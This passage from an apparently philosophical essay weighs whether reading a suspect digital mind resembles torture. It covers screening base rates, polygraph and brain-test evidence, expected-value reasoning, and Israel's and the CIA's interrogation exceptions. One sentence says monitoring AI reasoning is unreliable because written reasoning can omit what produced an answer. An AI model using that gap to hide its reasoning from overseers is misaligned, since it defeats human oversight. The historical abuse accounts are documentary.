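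### Which objections carry over

| Objection to torture | Unnoticed scan | Total scan | Copy questioned and deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| It causes severe suffering | Lapses | Lapses, unless the suspect knows and is severely distressed | Returns if interrogators use pain, threats or long isolation |
| It attacks the defenceless | Applies in part, and the suspect cannot even protest | Applies in part | Applies fully if the questioning is abusive |
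| It turns the victim against himself | Lapses | Lapses, unless the reading relies on prompting the suspect | Returns if interrogators force an answer |
| It is total domination | Stronger, if domination need not be felt | Stronger, because nothing stays private | Stronger, because interrogators can try again without limit |

A painless scan is not torture, and the objections to torture based on agony and self-betrayal give little reason to forbid it. But questioning a copy of someone's mind can involve everything that makes torture wrong, and may also end in a killing.

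For the two scans, the main objection left from the case against torture is domination, and it is not clear that this can support an absolute bar. Prisoners and people whose telephones the state taps are also under its power and cannot refuse, yet the law allows imprisonment and wiretapping under certain conditions. A defender of the bar has to explain why power over thought is different. Her best answer is probably that a prisoner can still think privately about what the state is doing to him and decide how to respond, while a person whose mind is constantly inspected cannot. Like the worry about self-censorship, this counts mainly against continuous reading, because after a single search the suspect can think in private again.

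## Whether anyone could know that the emergency is real

Anyone who would let the authority read the weapon designer's mind has to say how much evidence the authority needs first. The ticking-bomb case avoids this question by stipulating that officials know enough, but defenders of torture have also pointed to a few real cases in which officials supposedly did.

### The alleged real cases

In his 2008 paper, Luban examined three supposed real-life ticking bombs and concluded that they were disputed at best and urban legends at worst. Defenders of torture often cite the case of Abdul Hakim Murad, whom police in Manila arrested in January 1995 after he accidentally started a fire in his flat. The journalist Lorraine Adams, quoted in Reason's *Torture Addendum*, noticed that Murad's case was the only instance Dershowitz gave, and that he took it from a single newspaper story.

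The police had good grounds for suspicion. According to an account on OODA Loop, they found gallons of sulfuric and nitric acid in the flat, along with beakers, funnels and fuses, a week before Pope John Paul II was due in the city. They tortured Murad for weeks, and he told them about a plot to blow up airliners over the Pacific. But they did not know of any particular bomb when they began, and weeks of interrogation do not fit a scenario in which a bomb is about to go off.

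Writers also disagree about what made Murad talk. Luban (2005), in *Liberalism, Torture, and the Ticking Bomb*, attributes Murad's answers to a threat to hand him over to Israel, not to the torture. The two are harder to separate than Luban's argument requires, because a man whom the police have already tortured may believe a threat he would otherwise have dismissed.

Luban accepts that a real case could occur. A government might know that a group had sent people to carry out an attack, but not know the details, and catch a member who did. The journalist Mark Bowden reported a case like this in Israel. Luban points out that the interrogator got the information by tricking the captive, so the stipulation that only torture will work was false in that case.

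Officials can also be wrong about what a captive knows, even when the emergency is real. After the United States bombed Hiroshima, the Japanese secret police tortured Marcus McDilda, a captured American fighter pilot, to find out how many atomic bombs his country had and where it would drop the next one. McDilda knew nothing about the bomb, but he told them that there were a hundred and that Tokyo and Kyoto were next. The next bomb fell on Nagasaki. An accurate mind reader would have shown that McDilda had nothing to tell.

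The closest real matches to the hypothetical are probably kidnappings. Fried thinks Steinhoff's argument is strongest in two German cases, Daschner's and the Mook case, in which the police had caught a kidnapper who would not say where his victim was. Kidnappers usually have to reveal their crime to collect a ransom, so the police know there is a victim and can often tie the suspect to the demand. Someone secretly designing a weapon has no reason to tell anyone. Even in the Frankfurt kidnapping, though, Daschner did not know that the boy was already dead.

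Interrogators can face a real deadline even when there is no ticking bomb. During Argentina's Dirty War, the military campaign against suspected subversives in the 1970s, militants fled their hiding places once a member of their cell had been missing for 48 hours. Luban reports that the torture began because interrogators had only those two days to use what a captive knew. The information did expire, but it would presumably have led them to more militants whether or not any of them was about to attack. Albie Sachs, a South African whom the apartheid security forces tortured, wrote in a passage McMahan quotes that there is no ticking bomb in "99.9 percent" of cases of torture. His figure is an impression rather than a count, but it is consistent with the short list of alleged cases.

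In Manila, suspicion arose from acid in a flat, and in Frankfurt from a man collecting a ransom. A digital mind might leave no such external evidence until its design was finished. An authority that feared this would be tempted to search every mind for evidence.

### Screening a billion minds

Suppose that ten out of a billion digital minds are designing weapons. The authority has a test that flags 99.9 per cent of weapon designers and 0.1 per cent of innocent minds. Because nearly all the minds are innocent, the test flags about a million innocent minds along with the ten designers, so only about one flag in 100,000 is correct.

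The authority could then repeat the test on the minds that failed it, and again on those that failed twice. The table gives the average results.

| | Weapon designers still flagged | Innocent minds still flagged | Chance that a flagged mind is designing a weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| After one test | 9.99 | 1,000,000 | 0.001% |
| After two tests | 9.98 | 1,000 | 1% |
| After three tests | 9.97 | 1 | 91% |

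Two more tests would solve the problem only if the errors are independent, meaning that an innocent mind that has failed once is no more likely to fail again than any other innocent mind. The errors would be independent if they came from random noise, but not if they came from something lasting about the mind. A mind that studies weapons in order to defend against them has the same alarming thoughts every time the authority looks. Even if only 1,000 of the million innocent minds are like this, they will still be flagged after the third test. The chance that a flagged mind is guilty will then be about 1 per cent instead of 91, and further tests would not raise it.

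Switching to a different test helps only if the new test makes different mistakes. If engineers developed both tests from the same examples of dangerous thinking, both will probably misread the same minds. Human examiners can also share errors. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a scientific review for the American government, warns that examiners who see a colleague's verdict before giving their own will agree more often but probably be less accurate as a group. It also cites evidence that truthful people may react as liars do when others believe they are guilty, so one false alarm can help cause another.

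Copying can also multiply the test's errors. If a harmless mind has 50,000 nearly identical copies and the test misreads one, it will probably misread them all. If the test misses one copy of a guilty mind that has learned to disguise its plans, it will probably miss the others too. This second error is worse for the authority, because missing even one designer could allow the catastrophe.

The probabilities are very different when the authority already has strong evidence against one mind. Suppose that intercepted messages and an unexplained order for DNA make it 50 per cent likely that the mind is designing a weapon. If the same test flags the mind, that probability rises to 99.9 per cent, and if the test clears it, the probability falls to 0.1 per cent. Even if the other evidence made guilt only 1 per cent likely, a flag would raise the probability to 91 per cent.

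The outside evidence replaces the first two rounds of screening, and it is less likely to share the test's mistakes, because a record of a purchase does not depend on how anyone interprets a thought. An authority that starts with good evidence can therefore learn a great deal by reading one mind, but without such evidence, most of the people it flags will be innocent, even with a test far better than any that police now have.

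### Spies among ten thousand employees

The United States government has faced a smaller version of this problem in using the polygraph to look for spies among the staff of its nuclear weapons laboratories. The National Research Council illustrated the problem with a hypothetical group of 10,000 employees, ten of whom were spies. It assumed an accuracy index of 0.90, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and considered this better than anyone could expect of a polygraph. Examiners can set the test to flag more people or fewer.

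| Setting | Spies who fail | Spies who pass | Loyal employees who fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious | 8 | 2 | 1,598 |
| Lenient | 2 | 8 | 39 |

On the lenient setting, the test classifies more than 99.5 per cent of the employees correctly but misses most of the spies. An official who quoted only that figure would make a nearly useless test sound excellent.

The National Research Council also imagined giving the test to 10,000 criminal suspects, half of them guilty. Depending on the setting, between 83 and 98 per cent of the suspects who failed would be guilty, compared with between 0.5 and 5 per cent of the employees who failed the same test. The results differ because the proportion of guilty people, the base rate, is different in the two groups. The Council found that the base rate mattered far more than the accuracy of the test or the setting the examiners chose.

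False alarms harm people even when nobody punishes them. The Central Intelligence Agency at one point had several hundred officers with unresolved polygraph results, and some were in effect suspended for years. If the authority paused every mind that failed the first test while it investigated, it would pause about a million innocent minds.

A passed polygraph can also do harm. The Council found that many American security officials believed passing a polygraph cleared someone of suspicion. It calculated that Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who spied for Moscow, would probably have gone undetected for years even if he had taken three polygraphs. Officials who trusted the results might have relaxed the precautions that could have caught him.

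The Council advised against relying on the polygraph to screen employees and said that any agency using it should treat a failed test only as a reason to investigate further. The advice had limited effect. Six years later, the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* (2009) still listed expanding the department's programme as an option for Congress, alongside abolishing it.

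An advocate of mind inspection can answer that doctors also screen patients with imperfect tests, then order a more accurate test for those who test positive. The Council accepted the comparison but said no follow-up test existed for the polygraph. One might exist for digital minds, because the authority could screen them with an imperfect monitor and then read the flagged minds completely. This would reduce wrongful punishments, but the authority would have to read a million innocent minds completely to find ten weapon designers.

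### What brain tests can detect now

Newer tests look for memories instead of lies. In a concealed information test, the examiner shows the suspect a detail of the crime that only someone involved should recognise, such as the murder weapon, among similar but irrelevant items. Recognition tends to produce a larger P300, an electrical response in the brain that begins about a third of a second after the person sees the item. Laboratory studies have typically reported accuracy of 85 to 100 per cent.

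Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which volunteers act out a crime. Knappe, Ullsperger and Kirschner combined 54 such studies in a 2025 analysis of how well the P300 separates guilty people from innocent ones. In *P300-based memory detection applied to a mock terrorism scenario* (2026), the results varied with the detail that the examiner chose, from 0.63, which is not much better than guessing, to 0.94 on the same scale as the polygraph's accuracy index. Participants who tried to suppress the guilty memory produced slightly stronger responses than those who did not.

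Researchers disagree about whether the method works outside the laboratory, and even about whether anyone has tried it there. *Examining levels of processing using verbal & pictorial stimuli*, a study of a mock theft, reports good results but describes the method as untried in real criminal investigations. Farwell and Richardson (2023), in *Brain fingerprinting field study on major, terrorist crimes*, report 18 successful field tests on terrorism and other real crimes. Farwell invented the version they tested, so independent researchers would need to repeat the work before a court or security service relied on it.

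Even a perfect memory test of this kind could not discover an unknown weapon, because the examiner has to know what to show the suspect. The National Research Council suggested a use closer to the mind-reading case. After someone killed several Americans with anthrax in 2001, investigators could have tested people who worked with anthrax in government laboratories for knowledge of how to produce the grade used in the killings. Such a test would show who had the knowledge, but it would not distinguish the killer from a colleague who had learned the technique to develop a vaccine. Brain scanning has the same limitation when it measures familiarity. *Advanced neuroimaging and criminal interrogation in lie detection* describes showing a suspect a picture of the crime scene in a scanner to find out whether he has been there, but a neighbour or a postman might recognise the scene too.

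Monitoring the reasoning of AI systems avoids some of these difficulties, but it was still unreliable in 2026 because a model's written reasoning can leave out what produced its answer, and researchers can interpret only part of what happens inside the model.

### The argument from stakes

An advocate of inspection can accept all of this and reply that weak evidence is enough when the stakes are high. Writers on torture have often used examples with enormous stakes. Scheppele quotes the legal scholar Charles Black, who before 2001 imagined an atom bomb ticking in a city, and Posner, who imagined a terrorist with a suitcase full of smallpox virus. Black still stipulated that his captive knew where the bomb was. An advocate who argues from the stakes drops that stipulation and claims that the size of the catastrophe makes up for the lack of certainty.

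Let *p* be the probability that an intrusion will prevent a catastrophe, *L* the loss if the catastrophe happens, and *C* the cost of the intrusion. The argument holds that the intrusion is justified whenever

*p* × *L* > *C*.

Dividing both sides by *L* shows that *p* must be greater than *C*/*L*. If the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people alive and the intrusion is as bad as one death, *p* must be greater than one in eight billion. A painless reading is presumably much less bad than a death. If it is a thousandth as bad, the threshold falls to one in eight trillion, and counting the future generations who would never be born lowers it further.

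Part of this reasoning is sound. People often take precautions against unlikely disasters, and the National Research Council itself thought that a test that flagged more people made sense where a spy could do more damage. But we rarely have grounds for thinking that anything is as unlikely as one in eight billion, so by this reasoning an anonymous accusation, a strange remark, or the mere fact that the mind was intelligent would be enough to justify an intrusion.

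Under the formula, the authority could kill a mind without having any particular reason to suspect it. Suppose the authority knows that exactly one of the billion minds is designing a weapon that will kill all eight billion humans unless it is stopped, but has no idea which one. Each mind then has a one-in-a-billion chance of being the designer, which is eight times the required probability, so the authority could kill one chosen at random. The same reasoning applies to each of the others, so the authority could kill all billion of them, because a billion deaths are fewer than eight billion.

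Luban made the same point about torture with smaller numbers. A 1 per cent chance of saving a thousand people amounts to ten lives saved on average, and he asked whether interrogators could therefore torture up to nine people for it. He also imagined fifty captives, one of whom might know where Osama bin Laden was hiding, and asked whether interrogators should torture all fifty. He wrote that if only the numbers count, "anything, no matter how gruesome, becomes possible".

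There is also some chance that reading the mind will *cause* the catastrophe, perhaps because an inspector steals the design or the attempt provokes the mind's copies into releasing it. Nobody can say whether that chance is larger or smaller than one in eight billion, so the authority cannot use the formula to decide whether to read the mind. Philosophers call a similar problem Pascal's mugging, after a story in which an unarmed mugger persuades a man to hand over his wallet by promising him an enormous reward that the mugger almost certainly cannot deliver.

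### Counting false alarms and abuse

One reply is that *C* is too small. An authority that follows the formula will read every mind that meets the required probability, so it has to count the harm done by the whole programme, not by one reading. Suppose each of the million false alarms leads to an innocent mind being paused for a month, and each pause is about a thousandth as bad as losing a life. Together the pauses are as bad as losing a thousand lives, so the programme is justified only if it has at least a one in eight million chance of preventing the catastrophe. That is a thousand times the original figure but still tiny. Even if the authority killed all million innocent minds, the required probability would be only one in 8,000.

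The risk of abuse makes more difference, because abuse can do as much harm as the catastrophe. If *q* is again the added chance of a permanent tyranny, and tyranny is as bad as extinction, *p* must exceed *q* + *C*/*L*. If *q* is one in a thousand, the authority needs a chance of more than one in a thousand of preventing the catastrophe, which is about eight million times the original figure.

This reply lets an advocate keep the formula and still reject most intrusions. But the answer then depends on *q*, which officials have an interest in underestimating. The National Research Council declined to recommend this kind of calculation even for polygraphs. It saw no scientific basis for putting a small increase in the chance of catching a spy on the same scale as low morale in a laboratory, and extinction and tyranny are even harder to compare.

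### Requiring a minimum probability

The other reply is that intruding on someone requires a minimum probability of guilt, however large the threat. Criminal law works roughly like this. A judge who refuses a search warrant because the evidence is too weak does not usually change her mind on learning that the crime would be worse than she thought. A threshold deontologist could adopt the same rule and count a catastrophe towards her threshold only if it is reasonably likely.

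Any minimum will look arbitrary. Suppose it is 1 per cent, and the authority faces ten unrelated suspects who are each 0.9 per cent likely to be building a weapon. The authority may not read any of their minds, although the chance that at least one is guilty is almost 9 per cent. Most people would not accept that risk of extinction to spare ten suspects a painless search.

The rule also has to specify whether the minimum probability applies to the threat or to each suspect. In the screening example, the authority can be certain that ten of the billion minds are designing weapons, while the chance that any particular mind is doing so is only one in 100 million. The authority may therefore read everybody if the minimum applies to the threat, but nobody if it applies to each suspect, until there is evidence about a particular mind. Applying it to each suspect fits better with the idea that the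 mind has a right, because a mind has given no one a reason to search it if the only evidence is that other minds are dangerous. It also means accepting some catastrophes that screening would have prevented.

A more flexible version would make the minimum depend on how intrusive the search was. Airports scan every passenger without suspecting any of them, and most travellers accept this because the scan reveals so little. A program that looked only for weapon designs and reported nothing else might likewise need no individual suspicion, while a complete reading might require at least an even chance of guilt. But each of the million people flagged by the program's first search would have only about a one in 100,000 chance of being guilty, so the authority would need other evidence before reading any of their minds completely.

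## What happened when Israel and the United States allowed exceptions

Any minimum standard of evidence depends on the officials who apply it. Israel began letting interrogators use force on prisoners in 1987, and the United States did so in 2002. Both governments said they needed force to stop attacks. Public documents now show whom the interrogators used it on and what officials came to count as an emergency.

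### Moderate physical pressure

Israel's General Security Service, also called the Israel Security Agency or Shin Bet, interrogates terrorism suspects. In 1987 the government appointed a commission under Moshe Landau, a retired president of the Supreme Court, to examine the service's methods. According to the Los Angeles Times (1987), the commission condemned interrogators for regularly committing perjury in court but did not condemn all the force that the perjury had concealed.

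The *Report of the Landau Enquiry Commission of 1987* recommended that interrogators rely mainly on psychological pressure and deceit, and use "a moderate degree of physical coercion" when those failed. The commission relied on the necessity defence, reasoning that an interrogator who hurts a suspect to prevent terrorism chooses the lesser evil. A secret part of the report set out directives for interrogators. The commission thought that regulating coercion was more honest than leaving the security agency outside the law or pretending that it obeyed the law. Dershowitz later made a similar argument for torture warrants.

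The permission was wider than the ticking-bomb case from the start. Kremnitzer's *The Landau Commission Report* (1989) notes that the permission covered people suspected of "hostile terrorist activity", whether or not they knew about a bomb. An attack did not have to be imminent either, because the commission thought necessity applied as soon as an attack was "likely to materialize at any moment".

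B'Tselem (1992), an Israeli human rights organisation, described the interrogations of 41 Palestinians. Interrogators had deprived people of sleep, threatened and beaten them, and tied them up for long periods with sacks over their heads. None of the 41 was guilty, or even suspected, of the kind of activity the commission had in mind, and prosecutors charged only 12 of the 26 whom Israel had released. The 41 were not a random sample, so we cannot tell from their cases how common such treatment was.

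The Israeli government's own statements suggest that violent interrogation was common. In 1995 the prisoner Abd al-Samad Harizat died after interrogators from the General Security Service shook him violently. Prime Minister Yitzhak Rabin then told Israel Radio that interrogators had shaken about 8,000 detainees. Shaking was the harshest method in the agency's regulations, and the state later told the Supreme Court that interrogators used it only in very specific cases and as a last resort. In *Routine Torture* (1998), B'Tselem estimated that the agency interrogated between 1,000 and 1,500 Palestinians a year and tortured about 85 per cent of them.

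Judges had a chance to prevent some of this. On 13 November 1996 the Supreme Court, with the state's agreement, issued an interim order forbidding interrogators to use force on a prisoner named Muhammad Hamdan. The next day the state asked the court to cancel the order. In *Hamdan v. General Security Service* (1996), the judges heard the request that evening, studied secret material and found a well-founded suspicion that Hamdan had information that could prevent "an awful disaster". They cancelled the order, but added that they were not permitting anything illegal and had no opinion on the methods the agency planned to use, because nobody had told them what those methods were. The court acted as hastily as it might have in issuing a torture warrant, but without taking the responsibility that Dershowitz hoped a warrant would place on judges.

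### The 1999 judgment

Three years later, nine judges of the Supreme Court of Israel ruled on the methods themselves. *Public Committee Against Torture v. Israel* (1999) describes how interrogators tied suspects to low, tilted chairs with their heads in sacks while loud music played, or made them crouch on the tips of their toes. The court held that the agency had no authority to use these methods, or to shake suspects or keep them awake in order to break them. It cited the European ruling on the five techniques that Britain had used in Northern Ireland.

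The state had argued that if necessity makes an act lawful, senior officials may tell interrogators in advance when to do it. The court rejected this because the defence is for people who improvise in an unforeseen crisis. A passer-by who smashes a car window to save a child from the heat can plead necessity, but a city council cannot use that defence to issue rules on when its employees may smash windows. If Israel wanted such rules for interrogation, parliament would have to pass them.

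The court was prepared to assume that an interrogator who used force in a ticking-bomb case and was later prosecuted could plead necessity. It also accepted that the word "immediately" in the statute refers to the urgency of the act, not the closeness of the danger. The defence could therefore apply even if the bomb would not explode for weeks, provided that it was certain to explode and nothing else would prevent it. The judges added that the attorney general could adopt guidelines on when not to prosecute.

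One judge, Kedmi, agreed that the methods were illegal but could not accept that the state should be helpless in a ticking-bomb case. No other judge joined his proposal to suspend the judgment for a year, during which the attorney general could have approved exceptional methods in such cases.

The ruling seems to have made a large difference. The agency cancelled its system of permissions and warned interrogators that they could face charges. In July 2002 the newspaper *Haaretz* quoted a senior agency official as saying that interrogators had used exceptional methods on 90 Palestinians since the judgment, after classifying each as a ticking bomb. B'Tselem's earlier estimate implied that at least 850 prisoners were tortured each year. The figures are not strictly comparable, because one comes from the agency and the other from its critics, but the gap is too wide to dismiss. Ninety ticking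 bombs in under three years is still far more than anyone would expect from the few real cases philosophers discuss.

### Abu Ghosh and Tbeish

In 2007 Israeli forces arrested As'ad Abu Ghosh, whom they suspected of making explosives for Hamas in the West Bank city of Nablus. *'Pressure Techniques' and Oversight of Shin Bet Interrogations* (Chachko, 2017) reports that when ordinary questioning failed, the interrogators consulted their superiors and used what the court called "pressure techniques". Abu Ghosh then told them about an explosives laboratory on his roof. After receiving information suggesting that he also knew of an imminent attack, the interrogators used the techniques again. He named a man to whom he had given an explosive vest, and 17 days later investigators found the vest hidden in Tel Aviv.

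This case is harder for opponents of torture than most that defenders cite. There was a real bomb, and what Abu Ghosh revealed helped the investigators find it, probably saving many lives. But he did not know where the vest was, and another prisoner provided the information that led to it. Lawfare's *Back to the ‘Ticking Bomb’ Doctrine* doubts that the interrogators had no time to learn the same things lawfully. Abu Ghosh said that they had beaten him, bent his body into painful positions and threatened his family. The state denied some of this. The Supreme Court found that he had not proved torture and upheld the decision not to open a criminal investigation. It added that the interrogators could have used the methods even without being convinced that he knew about that particular vest.

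In the next case, the agency received intelligence in September 2012 that Firas Tbeish, who had been detained without trial for ten months, knew where Hamas had hidden more than ten weapons. According to the Supreme Court of Israel's judgment in *Tbeish v. Attorney General* (2018), interrogators used "special means" on him on 18 September, and he gave information that led them to a large number of weapons. They used special means again three days later because they suspected, partly from a polygraph test, that he was hiding a planned attack. He told them about more weapons, and his information helped them get another prisoner to admit to planning a kidnapping.

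The court accepted that nobody had known when the hidden weapons would be used. It held that the group's intention to use them for terrorism was enough to make the interrogation immediately necessary. Justice Amit conceded that this was not a classic ticking bomb, but thought the near-certainty of serious harm and the lack of alternatives justified the methods.

| | Who qualified | What made the act urgent enough |
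|---|---|---|
| Landau Commission, 1987 | People suspected of hostile terrorist activity | An attack could happen at any moment |
| Supreme Court, 1999 | A suspect who knew about a bomb | The explosion was certain, even if it was weeks away |
| *Abu Ghosh*, 2017 | A suspected bomb-maker | He probably knew of a coming attack, though perhaps not of the device that investigators later found |
| *Tbeish*, 2018 | A suspect who knew where weapons were hidden | His group intended to use them at some unknown date |

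The 1999 ruling narrowed the exception, and later cases widened it again without overruling any earlier decision. The 1999 ruling required the danger to be certain, but *Tbeish* accepted a high degree of certainty. Almost any armed group has hidden weapons and intends to use them, so a member who knows where they are could meet the test at almost any time.

The ban on advance permission also weakened. Under his guidelines, the attorney general considers, among other things, which officials approved an act before he decides whether to prosecute, and the agency has secret rules on how interrogators should consult those officials. Tbeish's lawyers argued that this amounted to advance authorisation. The judges replied that a lone interrogator sees only part of the intelligence, and that a senior officer may restrain him. According to both Chachko and Lawfare, the system now works much like the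 permission the court had forbidden.

The judges' reasons for consultation are sensible, because a government that expects to use force again would be reckless to let each interrogator improvise. But once officials have procedures for deciding when to use force, they are no longer reacting to something nobody foresaw. The court had called the ban absolute in 1999, but Mintz, one of the judges in *Tbeish*, referred to "the rule that torture is prohibited, apart from extremely exceptional cases", at least in the English translation.

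### Complaints and prosecutions

The necessity defence limits interrogators only if they might have to plead it before a judge. According to Lawfare, hundreds of complaints had led to a handful of disciplinary proceedings and no criminal ones by the time of *Abu Ghosh*. An unusual criminal investigation began in 2019 after interrogators left Samer Arbeed, whom they suspected of leading a fatal bombing, in hospital with kidney failure and broken ribs. The attorney general closed it in 2021 without charges.

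Tbeish's complaint shows why so few cases reach a court. He filed it in April 2013, and an inspector in the Ministry of Justice questioned ten of his interrogators in early 2016. They admitted using special means but denied most of what he described, including shaking him until he lost consciousness. The state closed the case that September. The Supreme Court gave little weight to a medical opinion written five years after the interrogation. It also thought he had weakened his account by refusing a polygraph test, although an earlier one had helped persuade interrogators to use special means on him.

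Israel told the United Nations that no complaint from 2006 to 2009 had ended in criminal charges, and argued, as Expatica reported, that this meant "no ill-treatment or torture took place". In its *Sixth periodic report submitted by Israel under article 19 of the Convention* (2021), Israel says that necessity arises in a "minute percentage" of the agency's interrogations of terrorism suspects. It also says that the methods are confidential, so nobody outside the state can check how the agency counts these cases.

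In 2016 the UN Committee against Torture criticised Israel for not ruling out the necessity defence in cases of torture. In 2018 Nils Melzer, the UN Special Rapporteur on torture, said that *Abu Ghosh* had given interrogators a judicially approved "license to torture". The Public Committee Against Torture in Israel (PCATI), which brought the 1999 case, lost confidence in Israeli remedies. *War crimes in the interrogation room* (2024) recounts that in 2022 PCATI and the International Federation for Human Rights asked the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court to investigate.

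The UN committee reviewed Israel again in November 2025, two years after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023 and the start of the war that followed. Arab News' *UN watchdog urges Israel to probe Gaza ‘torture’ claims* quotes the committee as "deeply concerned about reports indicating a de facto state policy" of organised and widespread torture. The committee called for an independent commission of inquiry and unequivocally condemned the Hamas attack. It expressed concern about reports but did not rule on individual cases. Adalah, a legal organisation that represents Palestinians in Israel, adds in its *Summary of Concluding Observations* that the committee found severely worse conditions across all places of detention. Abuse in prisons and army camps during a war may have little to do with the necessity defence, so these observations are weak evidence that the interrogation exception spread.

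### The American memoranda

In November 2001, before the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) held any prisoner in its new programme, its lawyers drafted a memorandum on how officers accused of torture might defend themselves. They cited "the Israeli example" as a possible basis for arguing that torture was necessary to prevent imminent harm that could not be prevented any other way. The Israeli court had hoped to limit this defence to improvised acts, but the CIA's lawyers were considering it before anyone had acted.

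The Justice Department went further on 1 August 2002. A memorandum by Jay Bybee, the head of its Office of Legal Counsel, interpreted the American statute against torture as counting physical pain as severe only if it was as intense as the pain of "organ failure, impairment of bodily function, or even death". The phrase came from health-benefits laws that define a medical emergency in similar words. Mental harm had to last for months or years. Bybee also wrote that the president's wartime powers might override the statute, and that an interrogator might plead necessity or self-defence. His legal opinion, on which officials could rely, used the argument from stakes. He reasoned that since al-Qaeda might acquire weapons of mass destruction, any harm to a prisoner would be insignificant compared with the harm of an attack.

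A second memorandum of the same date applied this reasoning to Abu Zubaydah, whom Pakistani and American forces had captured in March 2002. The CIA told the Justice Department that he was a senior al-Qaeda leader and that his interrogators were certain he was withholding information about planned attacks. Relying on this account, Bybee approved ten techniques, including slaps, confinement in a small box, sleep deprivation and waterboarding, in which interrogators pour water over a cloth on a prisoner's face so that he feels he is drowning. He warned that his advice might not apply if the facts were different.

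The CIA later concluded that Abu Zubaydah had not been a member of al-Qaeda. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Study of the Central Intelligence Agency's Detention and Interrogation Program* (2014) found that his interrogators had left him in isolation for 47 days without questioning him before they used the new techniques. They would hardly have waited so long if they had believed an attack was imminent.

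In August the interrogators waterboarded him at least 83 times. He revealed no plan for a new attack on the United States, but they still counted the operation as a success because they were now confident that he had none to reveal. They had been permitted to waterboard him on the condition that they were certain he knew something, but they used it to find out whether he did. They recommended the operation as a model for later prisoners.

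### From one prisoner to 119

In September 2001, President Bush authorised the CIA to detain people who posed a continuing, serious threat of violence to Americans or were planning terrorist attacks. The Senate committee counted 119 prisoners and found that at least 26 of them did not meet even this standard. The CIA held one of them, a man with an intellectual disability, only to put pressure on a relative. It held two others because of information that a prisoner had invented under torture. The CIA subjected Abu Hudhaifa to ice-water baths and kept him standing and awake for 66 hours, then released him because he was probably not the person it had been looking for.

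Bybee had approved the techniques for one prisoner, but interrogators used them on at least 39. In at least 17 of those cases, they did so without authorisation from headquarters. At one secret prison, officers also used methods that nobody in Washington had approved. Gul Rahman died there in November 2002, probably of hypothermia, after an officer ordered guards to chain him half-naked to a concrete floor.

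By 2005 the written criteria had loosened as well. A Justice Department memorandum that May recorded the CIA's definition of a prisoner suitable for these techniques. He had to be a senior member of al-Qaeda or an associated group, and a continuing threat if released. But he did not have to know of an imminent attack, because having helped plan earlier attacks was enough.

Even when the CIA claimed an attack was imminent, it could be wrong. In 2004 it obtained permission to use the techniques on Janat Gul because a source said Gul knew about a plot to attack before the American presidential election. Gul denied it, and his interrogators came to believe he was hiding nothing, but headquarters told them to continue. That October the source admitted he had made up the story.

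The methods also reached the armed forces. In December 2002 Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary, approved stress positions, forced nudity and the use of dogs at Guantánamo Bay, where interrogators wanted to break one prisoner who they suspected was meant to join the September 11 hijackers. He withdrew the approval six weeks later. The Senate Armed Services Committee's *Inquiry into the Treatment of Detainees in U.S. Custody* (2008) traced how similar methods had by then reached Afghanistan, and how units in Iraq copied their rules from there. A method approved for a suspected hijacker could now be used on Iraqis whom soldiers had picked up in raids, even though the United States accepted that the Geneva Conventions applied in Iraq.

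### The dispute over results

The Senate Intelligence Committee examined the 20 successes the CIA cited most often and rejected all of them. In some cases it found no connection between the success and anything a prisoner had said. In others the CIA already had the information, or had obtained it from the prisoner before using the techniques. Seven of the 39 prisoners produced no intelligence.

In its June 2013 response, the CIA admitted serious failings, including poor management of the early programme and delays in releasing people it should not have held. It also admitted that it had kept citing one prisoner's "dirty bomb" plot for years after deciding that the plot could never have worked. But it maintained that interrogations of prisoners who underwent the techniques had helped to stop attacks and save lives. It took no position on whether other methods would have produced the same information,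 which it called unknowable.

Six Republican members of the committee dissented, objecting that the majority's staff had interviewed nobody from the programme. The majority answered that a criminal investigation had made interviews impractical and that the CIA's inspector general had already questioned many of the same people. The Republicans also challenged the finding that Abu Zubaydah had given valuable information before the CIA used its techniques, because he gave some of it after interrogators had kept him awake for days. This is a fair objection to dating the start of coercion to August 2002.

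The two sides were partly answering different questions. If a prisoner tells interrogators something useful after they torture him, the torture may have "helped", even if he would have talked anyway. The ticking-bomb case requires that nothing else would have worked, which the CIA explicitly declined to claim. The evidence about who was in the prisons comes mostly from the CIA's own records, so it is stronger than the evidence about what torture achieved, which depends on what would have happened without it.

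Congress closed the exception in 2015, six years after President Obama ended the programme by executive order. The National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2016 limits interrogators of prisoners in armed conflict to the methods in the US Army's field manual, whichever agency they work for. It requires the government to keep the manual public and to ensure that its methods do not involve force or the threat of force. The manual still has a disputed appendix that lets interrogators isolate some prisoners and guarantees those prisoners only four hours of continuous sleep a day.

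### Whether the exceptions caused the spread

Both countries were under attack. Palestinian attackers killed 121 people in Israel between January 1996 and May 1998, according to the 1999 judgment, and al-Qaeda had killed nearly 3,000 people on September 11. Perhaps the violence led officials to torture more people, and would have done so whatever the law allowed. The political scientists Courtenay Conrad and Will Moore found some support for this in *What Stops the Torture?* (2010). They calculated that a state that tortures in one year has a 93 per cent chance of torturing in the next, and found that states rarely stop while they face violent opposition.

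Absolute bans do not stop abuse either. The French army tortured thousands of Algerians although French law did not permit it, and Israeli interrogators used force and lied about it before the Landau Commission permitted force. An advocate of exceptions can therefore argue that the commission only regulated what was already happening.

However, Israel's experience after 1999 suggests that the law matters too. The second Palestinian uprising began a year after the judgment and killed far more Israelis than the attacks of the 1990s. If violence alone determined how much interrogators tortured, they would have tortured more people than before, but the available figures suggest they tortured many fewer. The American documents also show actions that violence cannot fully explain. Fear of another attack may explain why the CIA waterboarded Abu Zubaydah, but not why it kept people in prison after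 learning it had detained the wrong people.

Two cases still cannot show that every exception spreads. Exceptions that grew into scandals led to court cases and Senate reports, but a country that used an exception once and then stopped might have left little record. Germany came close to making an informal exception when it let Daschner off with a suspended fine, and there is no sign that the German police took up torture as a result. But the exceptions that matter most are those governments make when they are afraid, and Germany was not facing a campaign of bombings.

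Researchers have also compared many countries to see whether joining a treaty against torture reduces it. *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?* (Oona Hathaway, 2002) studied 166 countries and found that those that had ratified human rights treaties often had no better records than the others, and sometimes had worse ones. This does not mean that treaties cause torture, because some governments that torture more are also more likely to join. *Political Institutions and Human Rights* (James Vreeland, 2008) found this pattern in dictatorships with several political parties, compared with other dictatorships, for the Convention against Torture. These regimes torture their active opponents and may also sign treaties to placate them.

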